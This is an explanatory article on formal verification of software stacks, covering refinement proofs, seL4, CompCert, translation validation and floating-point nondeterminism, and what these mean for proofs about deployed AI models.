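# End-to-End Verified Software Stacks and the Unverified Layers Beneath AI Models

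## What does end-to-end verification mean?

End-to-end verification is the attempt to prove mathematically, in a form a computer can check, that an entire computer system behaves as its designers specified. The proof has to extend from the application program, through every layer of software beneath it, to the hardware. In a preliminary study, Germany's cybersecurity research agency, Cyberagentur (2026), lists the usual layers from the bottom up: the physics of the electronics, gates and circuits, the processor, and software. Software meets hardware at the instruction set, the list of processor operations available to programs.

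Most proofs about neural networks cover only the top of this stack, where the network is treated as a mathematical function. A working model also depends on a file of weights, a serving program, several compilers, a driver and a set of chips, and almost none of these come with a proof.

### Specification, proof and refinement

Binary search, a method for finding a value in a sorted list, is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. The program keeps two positions, low and high, and checks the element midway between them. It discards the half that cannot contain the value and repeats until it finds the value or no elements remain.

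A specification is a precise statement of what a program or system must be proved to do. A specification for binary search could require that, given a list in ascending order and a value, the program returns a position that holds the value, or a negative number if no position does. The implementation is the code itself. Functional correctness means that the implementation meets its specification on every allowed input. This specification doesn't allow unsorted lists, so the code may do anything when given one.

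Testing cannot establish this property except for very small programs. *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* illustrates the problem with one line of C that computes x/y if x is less than y and y/x otherwise. Testing it with x = 4, y = 2 and then with x = 8, y = 16 covers both branches, but the program still divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, or when x = −1 and y = 0. A proof covers all inputs. Verification engineers write the proof in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, which checks every step for mistakes.

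A proof can be valid but describe a program that differs from the one that runs. In the textbook *Programming Pearls*, the computer scientist Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct and then tested it. Two decades later, *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported a bug in it. Bloch's own version in the Java library had contained the same bug for about nine years. The faulty line computes the midpoint as (low + high) / 2, which is correct for integers of unlimited size, but the code used 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.3 billion, the sum should be 2.5 billion. In Java it wraps around to −1,794,967,296, and half of that is not a valid list position. A proof assistant would also have accepted the original argument if its user had described the program with unlimited integers.

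The remedy is to treat the algorithm on unlimited integers and the program on 32-bit integers as two descriptions, and to prove how they relate. Refinement is a proved relation in which the higher-level description allows every behaviour of the lower-level one. The lower-level description need not include every behaviour that the higher-level one allows. If the program searches for 7 in the list 3, 7, 7, 7, 9, the specification allows three answers, and the code may return any of them.

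Klein and colleagues prove refinement by forward simulation. They choose a relation R between the states of the two descriptions, then show that whenever the lower description takes a step from a related state, the upper one has a matching step that leaves them related again. For binary search, R holds when the 32-bit words for low and high represent the same numbers as their unlimited counterparts. The faulty midpoint formula breaks R when low and high are 1.2 and 1.3 billion. The corrected formula, low + (high − low) / 2, preserves R. Since 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the difference lies between 0 and high, and adding half of it to low gives a result no greater than high, so no intermediate value overflows. Refinements also chain, so if the 32-bit program refines the algorithm and the algorithm refines the specification, the program refines the specification.

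Every verified stack depends on a trusted base (often called the trusted computing base), which is everything that has not been proved but must be right for a proved claim to hold in the world. For a stack whose layers are all joined by proof, *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) counts only the proof checker and the top and bottom layers. The checker is the smallest concern, since Klein and colleagues estimate that an independent one would take a few hundred lines of code. The bottom layer is physical hardware, which can differ from any formal description of it.

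The specification is at the top of the stack. If the binary-search specification left out the condition on the negative number, a program that always returns −1 would satisfy it, and the proof would be valid. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* that people's expectations of a system are informal, so no one can prove that a specification captures all of them, only that it has particular properties, such as confidentiality.

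### Joining the proofs of two layers

A proof about an upper layer usually has the form "if the layer below does A, then property P holds". A proof about the lower layer shows that it does G. Together, they prove P only if G implies A and both are written in the same formal terms. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) write that bugs commonly arise when the developers of adjacent layers make subtly different assumptions about the interface. They address this by verifying both layers against one formal model of the interface. The research project DeepSpec (2019) called such a specification "two-sided" because both the people who implement the layer and the people who build on it rely on it.

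Proving two components correct separately does not prove that they work correctly together. CertiCoq compiles the language of the Rocq proof assistant to C, and CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, can then compile the C code. But according to *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025), the theorem covering CertiCoq's components together was still unfinished.

Lööw and colleagues found a worse case when they connected CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, to a processor they had verified. The compiler's theorem assumed that certain pointers were aligned in memory, but the formal statement of this assumption was inconsistent. No machine could satisfy it, so the theorem was true but guaranteed nothing. The flaw was easy to repair, but it remained in the compiler's final theorem until somebody tried to prove that a particular machine satisfied the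 assumption.

Compilers translate source code into machine code, and there are two established ways to check that the translation is correct. One is to use a verified compiler, which its makers have proved, once, to preserve the meaning of every program it accepts. It may reject a program. The proof rules out silently producing wrong code, but normally only for source programs that never perform an undefined operation. The C standard leaves the overflow in the faulty midpoint calculation undefined, so a compiler proof based on that standard would not cover that line unless the proof of the source program first ruled out the overflow.

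Translation validation checks, after each compilation, that the output means the same as its source, without proving the compiler itself correct. A validator for the midpoint line would take the source formula and the machine instructions and use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to look for any low and high on which the two disagree. If the solver proves that there are none, the compiler translated that line correctly. The documentation of SBV, a programming library that sends such queries to solvers, includes a related example that checks whether the addition in the faulty midpoint formula can overflow. The solver returns a counterexample in which low and high are both 2,147,483,647 and the midpoint comes out as −1.

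For the operating-system kernel seL4, the choice between the two methods depended on whether the compiler's proof could be connected to the kernel's. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, compiled seL4 with CompCert but judged the result unsatisfactory. CompCert's proof and seL4's proof might interpret C differently, especially where operating-system code deliberately breaks the C standard, and the logics of the two proof assistants were not directly compatible. Sewell and colleagues instead compiled seL4 with the ordinary compiler GCC and validated its output against the same formal reading of the C code that the earlier seL4 proof had used.

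*A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) describes how tools check seL4's machine code against its C code. The tools convert both into one simple graph language. They then check, function by function, whether equivalent inputs lead to equivalent outputs, using induction for loops of unknown length. But engineers must repeat the check after every change, and a validator can fail to confirm a correct translation.

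### One request to a language model

The same kinds of joint occur throughout the stack beneath an AI model, and there are more of them. Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot.

The weights file holds the model's learned parameters, often billions of numbers. The model definition, usually a short program, specifies the sequence of operations that turns those parameters and the question into logits, the scores a language model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The inference engine schedules the request among those of other users, manages memory and calls GPU kernels to do the arithmetic. A GPU kernel is a small program that thousands of threads on a graphics processor run in parallel, for example to multiply matrices.

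Compilers translate the source code of the engine and the GPU kernels into machine code, the encoded instructions that a processor executes. They do this partly in advance and partly while the system runs. The driver sends GPU kernels and data to the graphics processor. The operating system divides memory and processor time among programs, and the operating-system kernel is the part of it that runs with full hardware privilege. An instruction-set model formally describes what each machine instruction does, and the chip's circuits carry the instructions out. When the logits come back, the engine selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

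An error at any of these points can change the answer even if the weights file is intact and every theorem about the network is true. For example, a GPU kernel might skip the last column of a matrix whose width is not a multiple of 16, or the engine might read one user's memory block instead of another's.

### The form of an end-to-end theorem

A theorem that covered the whole descent would have roughly this shape:

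*For every input x in a set D, every starting state s of hardware H in which the binary B and the weight bytes W are in memory and x is at the input, and every output y that H can produce from s, the property P(x, y) holds.*

Each letter specifies something that informal claims about a model tend to leave open. D sets the scope of the guarantee. B and W are exact strings of bytes, so the theorem does not cover a recompiled engine or a weights file with rounded parameters until someone updates the proof. H is a formal description of the hardware, and the assumption that the actual chip matches it is part of the trusted base. P can be modest, such as "every logit lies within 0.01 of its exact value", or ambitious, such as "the answer never helps anyone to build a weapon", which nobody has stated formally.

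Lööw and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for a program that counts words. The theorem assumes that the input is no larger than about 5 megabytes, that the compiled program, the system-call code and the input text are in memory at the start, and that the devices around the processor behave as modelled. Under those conditions, the processor, as described in a hardware design language, eventually halts. Its output is then the correct count or, if memory has run out, an initial part of the correct output. The guarantee of halting strengthens the theorem, because a machine that never produces an output also never violates P.

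The phrase "verified AI model" usually refers to something much narrower. A typical claim concerns a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, and holds that no change to an image below a certain size alters its label. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write it as

f(x; θ) ≥ 0 for every x in D,

where θ stands for the parameters and f for the score of the right class minus the score of each other class. This f is an exact-arithmetic model, that is, a network or GPU kernel treated as a function on real numbers with no rounding. The formula contains no B, no W and no H.

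The deployed network is the function that the actual software and hardware compute, rounding and order of operations included. Szász and colleagues write r(x; θ, E) for the set of outputs it can produce in an environment E, which takes in the number format, the hardware, the software optimisations and the order of operations. The claim that matters to a user is

z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x; θ, E) and every x in D that the machine can represent.

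Szász and colleagues report that all the leading verification tools they know of try to prove the first formula, which concerns exact outputs, and that this does not imply the second, which concerns deployed outputs. To prove the second, someone would have to show that deployed outputs stay within some distance δ of the exact ones, and then prove the stronger exact claim f(x; θ) ≥ δ. The size of δ depends on the engine, the compilers, the GPU kernels and the chip.

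### Why rounding and order matter

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates the resulting loss of precision with three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but three digits can hold only 1250, so the remaining 3.4 is lost.

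Single precision, a common 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits. From 2²⁴ (16,777,216) upward, neighbouring single-precision numbers are at least 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 can't be represented and rounds to 2²⁴. In a minimal example from Szász and colleagues, the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, worked from left to right, gives 0 in single precision but the correct answer, 1, in double precision, which keeps 53 significant binary digits.

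With more digits, the same problem occurs at larger numbers. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the machine rounds downward, as Szász and colleagues specify, or to the nearest number, as is usual. It gives 2 if the machine rounds upward. Reordering the terms as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

| Sum, from left to right | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ | single | 0 |
| 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ | double | 1 |
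| 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ | double | 0 |
| 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 | double | 1 |

A matrix multiplication consists of many such sums, and the model definition does not fix the order of the additions within each one. The GPU kernel determines that order when it divides a sum among the processor's cores, and the division can depend on how many requests the inference engine has batched together. Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25. The inputs ranged from −1,000 to 1,000, so products of up to a million cancelled one another. A trained network would probably show far smaller gaps. Repeating either calculation gave the same result every time.

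Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The starting state s in the theorem above would therefore have to include other users' requests, unless the engine and its GPU kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch.

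## What did seL4 and CompCert prove, and at what cost?

Two projects provide the best evidence of what it takes to prove software of practical size correct. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel. A team at the Australian research organisation NICTA and the University of New South Wales first proved it correct in 2009. CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed at the French research institute Inria. Both are in commercial use. Heiser's overview, *seL4*, lists NIO's electric cars among the kernel's deployments, and the German company AbsInt sells CompCert.

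seL4 is a microkernel, meaning that only the most basic mechanisms run with full hardware privilege. Device drivers, file systems and networking run on top of it as ordinary programs. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the 2009 version consisted of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, while mainstream operating systems run to tens of millions of lines. A program on seL4 can use a page of memory or send a message to another program only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies an object and confers particular rights over it.

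### From security properties to machine code

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe seL4 at five levels of detail and link the levels by proof. From the top down, they are:

1. The security properties limit what programs running on seL4 can do to one another. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authority, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn another program's data without authority.
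2. The abstract specification gives the effect of every system call (a request from a program to the operating system), including how the program must encode its arguments, but not how seL4 produces that effect.
3. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures.
4. The C code implements them efficiently.
5. The binary contains the machine code that the processor runs.

The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, differs greatly between the two specifications and the C code. According to Klein and colleagues' earlier article, *seL4*, the abstract specification lets it pick any ready thread, or an idle thread that does nothing. In the executable specification, it keeps queues of threads by priority and searches them in order. The C code builds those queues from arrays and pointers. Because the queues duplicate information in each thread's own record, the team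 had to prove that the two stay consistent.

The developers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a tool translated it into the executable specification. Programmers then rewrote the prototype in C by hand. Nobody has to trust either translation, because the proof relates the specification inside Isabelle directly to the C code. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification. Their model lets user programs do anything to the memory they can access, so the result holds even if those programs are malicious.

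Most of the work went into invariants, which are properties that hold before and after every system call. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 of them. Several justify a shortcut that seL4 takes before it reuses a block of memory. Reuse is safe only if nothing still refers to an object in the block, but searching all of memory for references would be slow. Instead, seL4 checks whether the block's capability has any descendants in a tree that records how capabilities derive from one another. The invariants guarantee that every object in use has a capability, and that any capability to an object inside the block descends from the block's own. So if the block's capability has no descendants, nothing in the block is in use. The check is a single pointer comparison, but every operation in seL4 has to preserve the invariants that make it safe.

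The team proved the security properties about the abstract specification, which is much simpler than the code. Refinement preserves integrity, so that proof extends to the C code with no further work, but refinement does not preserve confidentiality. If a specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, an implementation could refine it and still make the choice depend on a secret, which other programs could infer from the order in which threads run. Klein and colleagues had to remove such free choices from the abstract specification and update the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. The confidentiality proofs themselves took about 20 person-months.

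Sewell and colleagues' translation validation covered the last step, from C to the binary. It confirmed every function in the original proof, except those that operate the hardware directly, when GCC compiled seL4 at -O1, a modest optimisation level. The developers normally compile at the more aggressive -O2, where the tools had confirmed 214 of 266 functions by 2014. Of the remaining 52 functions, 38 contained hardware operations that the C model does not define, one had a nested loop, and the tools failed on the other 13. Compiling at -O1 instead typically made system calls 15–25% slower, so at that time the complete chain of proof required a slower kernel.

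### Eleven person-years or twenty?

Klein and colleagues break down the effort as follows.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing seL4 | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Proof of a faster path for common messages | 0.4 |
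| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Binary verification | 2 |
| Specification and proof for configuring systems | 2 |

The 11 person-year figure covers only the two proofs between the abstract specification and the C code. Including the reusable tools and libraries brings the total to about 20 person-years, and including the writing of seL4 itself brings it to 22.7, which Klein and colleagues use to calculate a total cost per line. All the proof work in the table totals 29 person-years.

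Published line counts for seL4 also differ. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Heiser's blog, complains that authors keep citing "20 person-years and 200,000 lines" as the cost of verifying seL4. The 200,000 lines include automatically generated proofs, and people wrote 165,000. Heiser's 2026 overview pairs the 11 person-years with the 200,000 lines and with 8,500 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems says the 2009 proof covered only 7,500 lines of C because it left out 1,200 lines of boot code.

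Klein and colleagues estimated that a team repeating the work for a new microkernel would need 8 person-years, 6 for the proof and 2 for the code. Ordinary development of a system like seL4, with no proof, would take 4 person-years according to a standard cost model. They also calculated that seL4 cost $362 per line, against an industry rule of thumb of about $1,000 per line for software certified to the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. The 8-person-year estimate is a forecast by people who already had the tools and experience, so a new team should expect to need more time.

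The proof relating the executable specification to the C code revealed 144 bugs, in addition to 16 that students and other early users had already found. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places that programmers had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed seL4 or opened a security hole. For example, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but one piece of code checked for zero instead. The proof between the two specifications had already led to about 500 changes, roughly half of which corrected design errors.

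The proof grew from 2009 to around 500,000 lines by 2015 and, according to Heiser's *seL4*, to well over a million in 2026. seL4 itself still has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. The additional proof covers security, new features and other processor architectures.

### Why effort grows faster than the specification

Papers on verified systems often compare lines of proof per line of code. microkerneldude argues that this ratio means very little, using a sorting function as an example. A function that ignores the input values and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy a specification that requires only ascending output of the right length. A full specification also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Proving that takes a much longer proof for the same code.

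The post compares seL4 with three other verified systems. CertiKOS is an operating-system kernel, SeKVM is a hypervisor (software that runs several operating systems on one machine), and Ironclad is a set of secure applications and the software beneath them. Ironclad's developers relied mainly on automated solvers, and the others on interactive proof.

| System | Code (thousand lines) | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification |
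|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

seL4 has the most proof per line of code, but CertiKOS has twice as much per line of specification. Even the last column can mislead, because dividing by the size of the specification makes sense only if proofs grow in proportion to it.

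Proofs seem to grow faster than the statements they prove. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results that make up a large proof, from seL4 and two other software projects. They measured the size of each lemma's statement by counting the distinct definitions it involves. Within each project, proof length grew roughly with the square of that number, so a statement twice as large needed a proof about four times as long.

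The claim that total effort grows with the square of the specification's size combines this finding with others. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the effort on six parts of the seL4 proofs was roughly proportional to their length in lines. If effort grows with proof length, and proof length grows with the square of statement size, effort should grow with that square too. But they point out that the studies measured different things, and nobody has shown that the number of definitions in a lemma tracks the number of lines in a specification. The quadratic fit also depended on discounting definitions that appear in a statement but not in its proof. Other researchers examined about 200 entries in a public archive of Isabelle proofs and found a strong quadratic relationship in only about 50. Software verification was well represented among those, so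 the rule is more plausible for programs than for mathematics in general, but it is too uncertain to use for setting a budget.

Something like this is also to be expected because each new feature tends to add invariants, and every operation in the system, old and new, has to preserve each invariant. Doubling the features therefore doubles both the number of invariants and the number of operations to check against each one.

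After the seL4 team finished the proof between the two specifications, it added single-use capabilities for replying to messages. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but reverification took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort, because the change broke assumptions about how capabilities behave throughout seL4. By contrast, a new system call that only combined existing ones took a day to write and about a week to verify.

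Dividing a system into modules should reduce the effort of verifying it. If verifying a specification of size S takes effort cS², then k equal modules of size S/k take k × c(S/k)² = cS²/k in total, so ten modules would take a tenth of the effort. This estimate is optimistic, because the modules' specifications usually add up to more than the original and somebody also has to prove that the modules work together. microkerneldude doubts that modules would help with seL4 at all, because a microkernel's designers have already moved every easily separable part elsewhere.

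### What seL4 takes on trust

In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the developers set out the main parts of the trusted base:

- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, correctly loads seL4 and puts it into a valid initial state.
- The handwritten assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, is correct. It handles entry to and exit from seL4 and some direct access to hardware.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts. Assembly code also manages the processor's caches, including the one that stores recent translations of memory addresses, and the proofs assume that it does so without affecting the rest of seL4.
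- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, as graphics processors and network cards do, are absent or behave properly. Otherwise, such a device could overwrite seL4 itself.
- For confidentiality, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak. The developers say outright that this is false, because the model leaves out time. A program might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes.

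The proofs also apply to only one processor core. The developers proved many properties of how seL4 manages its own view of memory, but they could complete the proofs in Isabelle without considering every way that view could go wrong.

The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every unverified category, including boot code and assumptions about hardware and compilers. It has also found defects in mature but unverified versions of seL4, such as the multicore one. This is the developers' own account, but they have had more than 15 years of testing and deployment to find a counterexample. Earlier, when the team verified the hand-optimised code for passing common messages, it found several rare defects. Fixing them initially raised the time to pass a message from 224 to 259 processor cycles, but later optimisation brought the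 verified version down to 227.

### What is proved on each processor

A proof for one processor architecture does not automatically carry over to another. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with announcements from Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the proofs. A dash means neither source lists a completed proof.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary correctness |
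|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | yes | April 2025 | August 2026 | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | June 2026 | – | – | – |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | – | – | – |

The mixed-criticality configuration limits how much processor time each program can use, so that urgent tasks such as braking a car can share a processor with less important ones. In March 2026, Heiser expected its verification to finish in 2027. Proofcraft announced the functional correctness proof for RISC-V on 29 June 2026 and still has to adapt it to 64-bit Arm.

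On 21 August Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. Work continues on a design in which each core runs its own copy of seL4. Servers that run AI models mostly use many-core x86 or 64-bit Arm processors, for which the table lists no binary proof.

### CompCert's theorem

Where the seL4 team checked one program's machine code, CompCert's developers proved a result about every program the compiler accepts. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, states it as a refinement theorem. Write compile(p) = OK(t) if the compiler accepts the source program p and produces the assembly program t, and Beh(p) for the set of behaviours that p can have. Then:

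*If compile(p) = OK(t), and p can never perform an undefined operation, then Beh(t) ⊆ Beh(p).*

A behaviour is the sequence of a program's observable events, such as system calls, and whether the program stops or runs forever. The theorem does not cover speed. It also assumes unlimited memory, so a compiled program can still run out of stack space on a real machine.

The 2011 version of CompCert translated C to assembly through nine intermediate languages. Suppose a program contains the line y = 8 * i++, which multiplies i by 8 and then increases i by 1. An early pass separates the two effects into t = i, then i = t + 1, then y = 8 * t. Later, the compiler chooses machine instructions and can replace the multiplication by 8 with a faster shift of three binary places. It then converts the program into a graph of small steps, which it can optimise, for example by replacing a calculation on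 constants with its result. The remaining passes assign variables to processor registers, put the steps back into a single sequence, lay out the stack and produce assembly instructions.

Each pass has its own proof. The Hasp Project's lecture slides, *Formal Verification of Compilers*, explain the usual method, a simulation argument like seL4's but in the opposite direction. The proof shows that for every step of the program before the pass, the translated program can take zero or more steps that produce the same events. This means only that the translated program can behave like its source. But if the translated program is deterministic, it has only one possible behaviour, so that behaviour must match the source's.

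Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes an early version of CompCert with 42,000 lines of Rocq, which took about 3 person-years. Of those lines, 14% were the compiler's algorithms, 10% defined the meaning of the languages and 76% were proof, or about 5.4 lines of proof for each line of compiler. By 2011 the total was 50,000 lines and 4 person-years, and by 2018, according to the Hasp Project, it was about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years.

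CompCert's ratio of proof to code is less than a third of seL4's, but the code is very different. Leroy wrote CompCert's algorithms in Rocq's own functional language, without the pointers and shared data that complicate the proofs about seL4's C code. CompCert also divides naturally into passes, each with a proof of at most a few thousand lines. Both projects progressed at similar rates, around 15,000 lines per person-year for seL4 and between 12,500 and 17,000 for CompCert in 2011 and 2018. This fits the finding that effort is roughly proportional to the length of the proof, though CompCert's totals also include the compiler and its specifications.

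On 64-bit Arm, programs compiled with CompCert also run more slowly, at about 90% of the speed that GCC 11 achieves at -O1, according to the CompCert manual.

### What CompCert takes on trust

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines where errors could still lead to incorrect machine code, from the formal models of C and assembly to the way CompCert calls external algorithms.

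CompCert's proof starts after other software has turned the text of a program into a data structure. The preprocessor, which combines source files and expands abbreviations, is outside the theorem, as is part of the parser and type-checker. The proof ends at a description of assembly code, which an ordinary assembler and linker then turn into a binary. Errors in the models of C and assembly can matter as much as errors in these unproved steps, because CompCert could correctly preserve a meaning that matches neither C programmers' understanding nor any processor manual. The memory model, for example, has an unlimited supply of separate blocks, whereas a processor has one finite range of addresses.

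CompCert deliberately leaves some of its algorithms unproved. It uses ordinary OCaml code to assign variables to registers, and a proved checker rejects any wrong assignment. This works well as long as the OCaml code always returns the same result for the same input, as Rocq assumes every function does. But an OCaml routine can store information between calls and return a different result, and a proof that relied on the assumption would then not apply.

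A tool extracts OCaml code from CompCert's Rocq development, and the OCaml compiler turns that code into an executable. *Œuf*, by Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues, calls extraction "a large complicated process" and counts it in the trusted base. The proof also uses several axioms beyond Rocq's basic logic, such as the axiom that two functions are equal if they always give equal results. Logicians consider these axioms safe, so they are a much smaller concern than extraction or the linker.

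### Testing CompCert against GCC and LLVM

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen et al., 2011) tested how much CompCert's proof helped. Its tool, Csmith, generates random C programs with no undefined behaviour, so each program should give the same output whichever compiler builds it. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled the programs with several compilers at several optimisation levels and looked for checksums that differed.

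*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* describes three years of testing with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The testing led to reports of more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compiler systems. At least 49 of the GCC bugs and 75 of the LLVM bugs were in the middle end, the part of a compiler that performs most general optimisations. Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle end. In a passage that the seL4 project and AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* both quote, the paper reports that the CompCert version under development in early 2011 was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of trying.

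They did find errors in earlier versions of CompCert. One involved the expression −1 <= (1 && x), which is always true in C, because (1 && x) is either 0 or 1. CompCert treated the comparison as unsigned, so −1 became 4,294,967,295 and the result was false. This bug and five similar ones were in the unproved front end. Leroy later extended the proof to cover the conversions between integer types that had caused these bugs.

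Two other bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has a 16-bit field for a memory offset, but the model did not limit the offset's size, so CompCert could generate an instruction with an offset too large for the field. The proof was valid for the processor as modelled. The assembler rejected the invalid instruction, so the error did not silently produce a wrong program.

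The bug counts do not rank the compilers fairly, because GCC and LLVM are much larger and perform many more optimisations. Csmith also did not generate floating-point arithmetic, which makes up most of the computation in a neural network. The location of the bugs is better evidence, because optimisation was a major source of errors in the other compilers, but six CPU-years of testing found none in CompCert's verified optimisations.

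Klein and colleagues report that when the seL4 team first compiled the operating-system kernel with CompCert, the resulting kernel crashed, even though both the kernel and the compiler were verified. The linker scripts that arranged seL4 in memory relied on GCC behavior that the C standard does not guarantee. Neither the proof of the C code nor CompCert's theorem covered those scripts. Translation validation, however, removes the linker from seL4's trusted base, because it starts from the binary that the linker produces.

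## Has anyone joined proofs from application to hardware?

CompCert's proof ends at assembly code and seL4's at a binary, and neither covers the programs above or the circuits below. Since the 1980s, a handful of projects have tried to join proofs across all these layers, so that a single theorem describes what a user would see the machine do. Some succeeded, but only for small systems, and each simplified or left out something that ordinary computers need. The most recent proof, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), covers a Unix-like operating-system kernel and several programs running on it, but stops at a formal model of the processor.

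### From the CLI stack to a light bulb

Bevier, Hunt and Young (1987), in *Toward Verified Execution Environments*, planned a "vertically verified" computer, in which every layer provably implements the one above. They described each layer as a function that takes a machine state s and a number of steps n and returns the resulting state. A lower machine correctly implements an upper one if, for every legal state s and every n, there is a number k such that

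upper(s, n) = up(lower(down(s), k)).

Here, *down* translates an upper state into a lower one, and *up* translates a lower state back into an upper one. The numbers *n* and *k* differ because one step of the upper machine may take many steps of the lower one. Two such theorems combine only if the lower machine in one is exactly the upper machine in the other, so the plan was to write every layer in the same logic.

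Computational Logic, Inc. (CLI) built the stack. Bevier, Hunt and colleagues (1989), in *Special Issue on System Verification*, described its four verified components: a 32-bit processor designed down to its logic gates, an assembler, a compiler for a small language related to Pascal, and a simple operating-system kernel. Manufacturers could not build the processor, because some of its gates had to drive an unrealistic number of others. In 1991 Warren Hunt and Bishop Brock verified a successor, the FM9001, which was manufactured. Matt Wilding then proved that a Nim-playing program would play a winning strategy whenever one existed, and proved limits on its instruction count and stack size. The chip, the language tools and the program all worked the first time, though nobody had tested them in the conventional way.

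The stack's weak point was its languages, which J Moore, one of its main architects, called "too simple to be of practical use" in a passage quoted by Lööw and colleagues. For example, the languages lacked input and output. The verified compilers also could not themselves run on the stack.

The Verisoft project of the 2000s was more ambitious. It aimed to verify an email client running on a small operating-system kernel and a much more complex processor. The processor, VAMP, worked on several instructions at once and could execute them out of order. According to Lööw and colleagues, an unverified tool translated its design into Verilog, the hardware description language used to generate the circuit. The project also verified a compiler's algorithm and about 1,500 lines of code implementing it, but not the compiler's parsing or input and output. It had no verified way to translate the compiler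 itself into machine code, so the compiler could not run on VAMP with a complete guarantee. A follow-up project tried to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor but did not finish the proof.

Lööw and colleagues closed both of these gaps in 2019. Their theorem covers the word-counting program down to the Verilog description of a processor called Silver, and they proved a similar theorem for the CakeML compiler running on Silver. They did this by simplifying the machine, which has no operating system and finishes each instruction before starting the next. Compiling a one-line program took about four hours on Silver, compared with two or three seconds on a modern Intel processor.

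Lööw and colleagues still had to trust the tool that turned the Verilog into a circuit and the board that ran the circuit. They also relied on a Python script, running under Linux on a separate Arm processor, to load the memory and handle output. They consider this dependence easy to remove.

The first programs run on Silver failed because the memory layout and startup code were slightly wrong. The compiler's theorem allowed these failures because it let a program stop early if it ran out of memory, and the formal definition of running out of memory included a failed startup check.

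Erbsen and colleagues argued in 2021 that earlier stacks had made the problem easier by limiting how the application interacted with the outside world, inventing new instruction sets, and using unrealistic input and output. They chose an internet-connected light bulb and a processor for RISC-V, an open instruction set that commercial chips also use. The application, drivers, compiler and processor form one object in Rocq, with one correctness proof. The theorem, which MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Hardware* describes as covering "everything digital", restricts the sequence of inputs and outputs that the processor can produce while running the program. *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*, a 2020 talk on the project by Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues, described a modular proof that does not fix in advance which devices the processor connects to.

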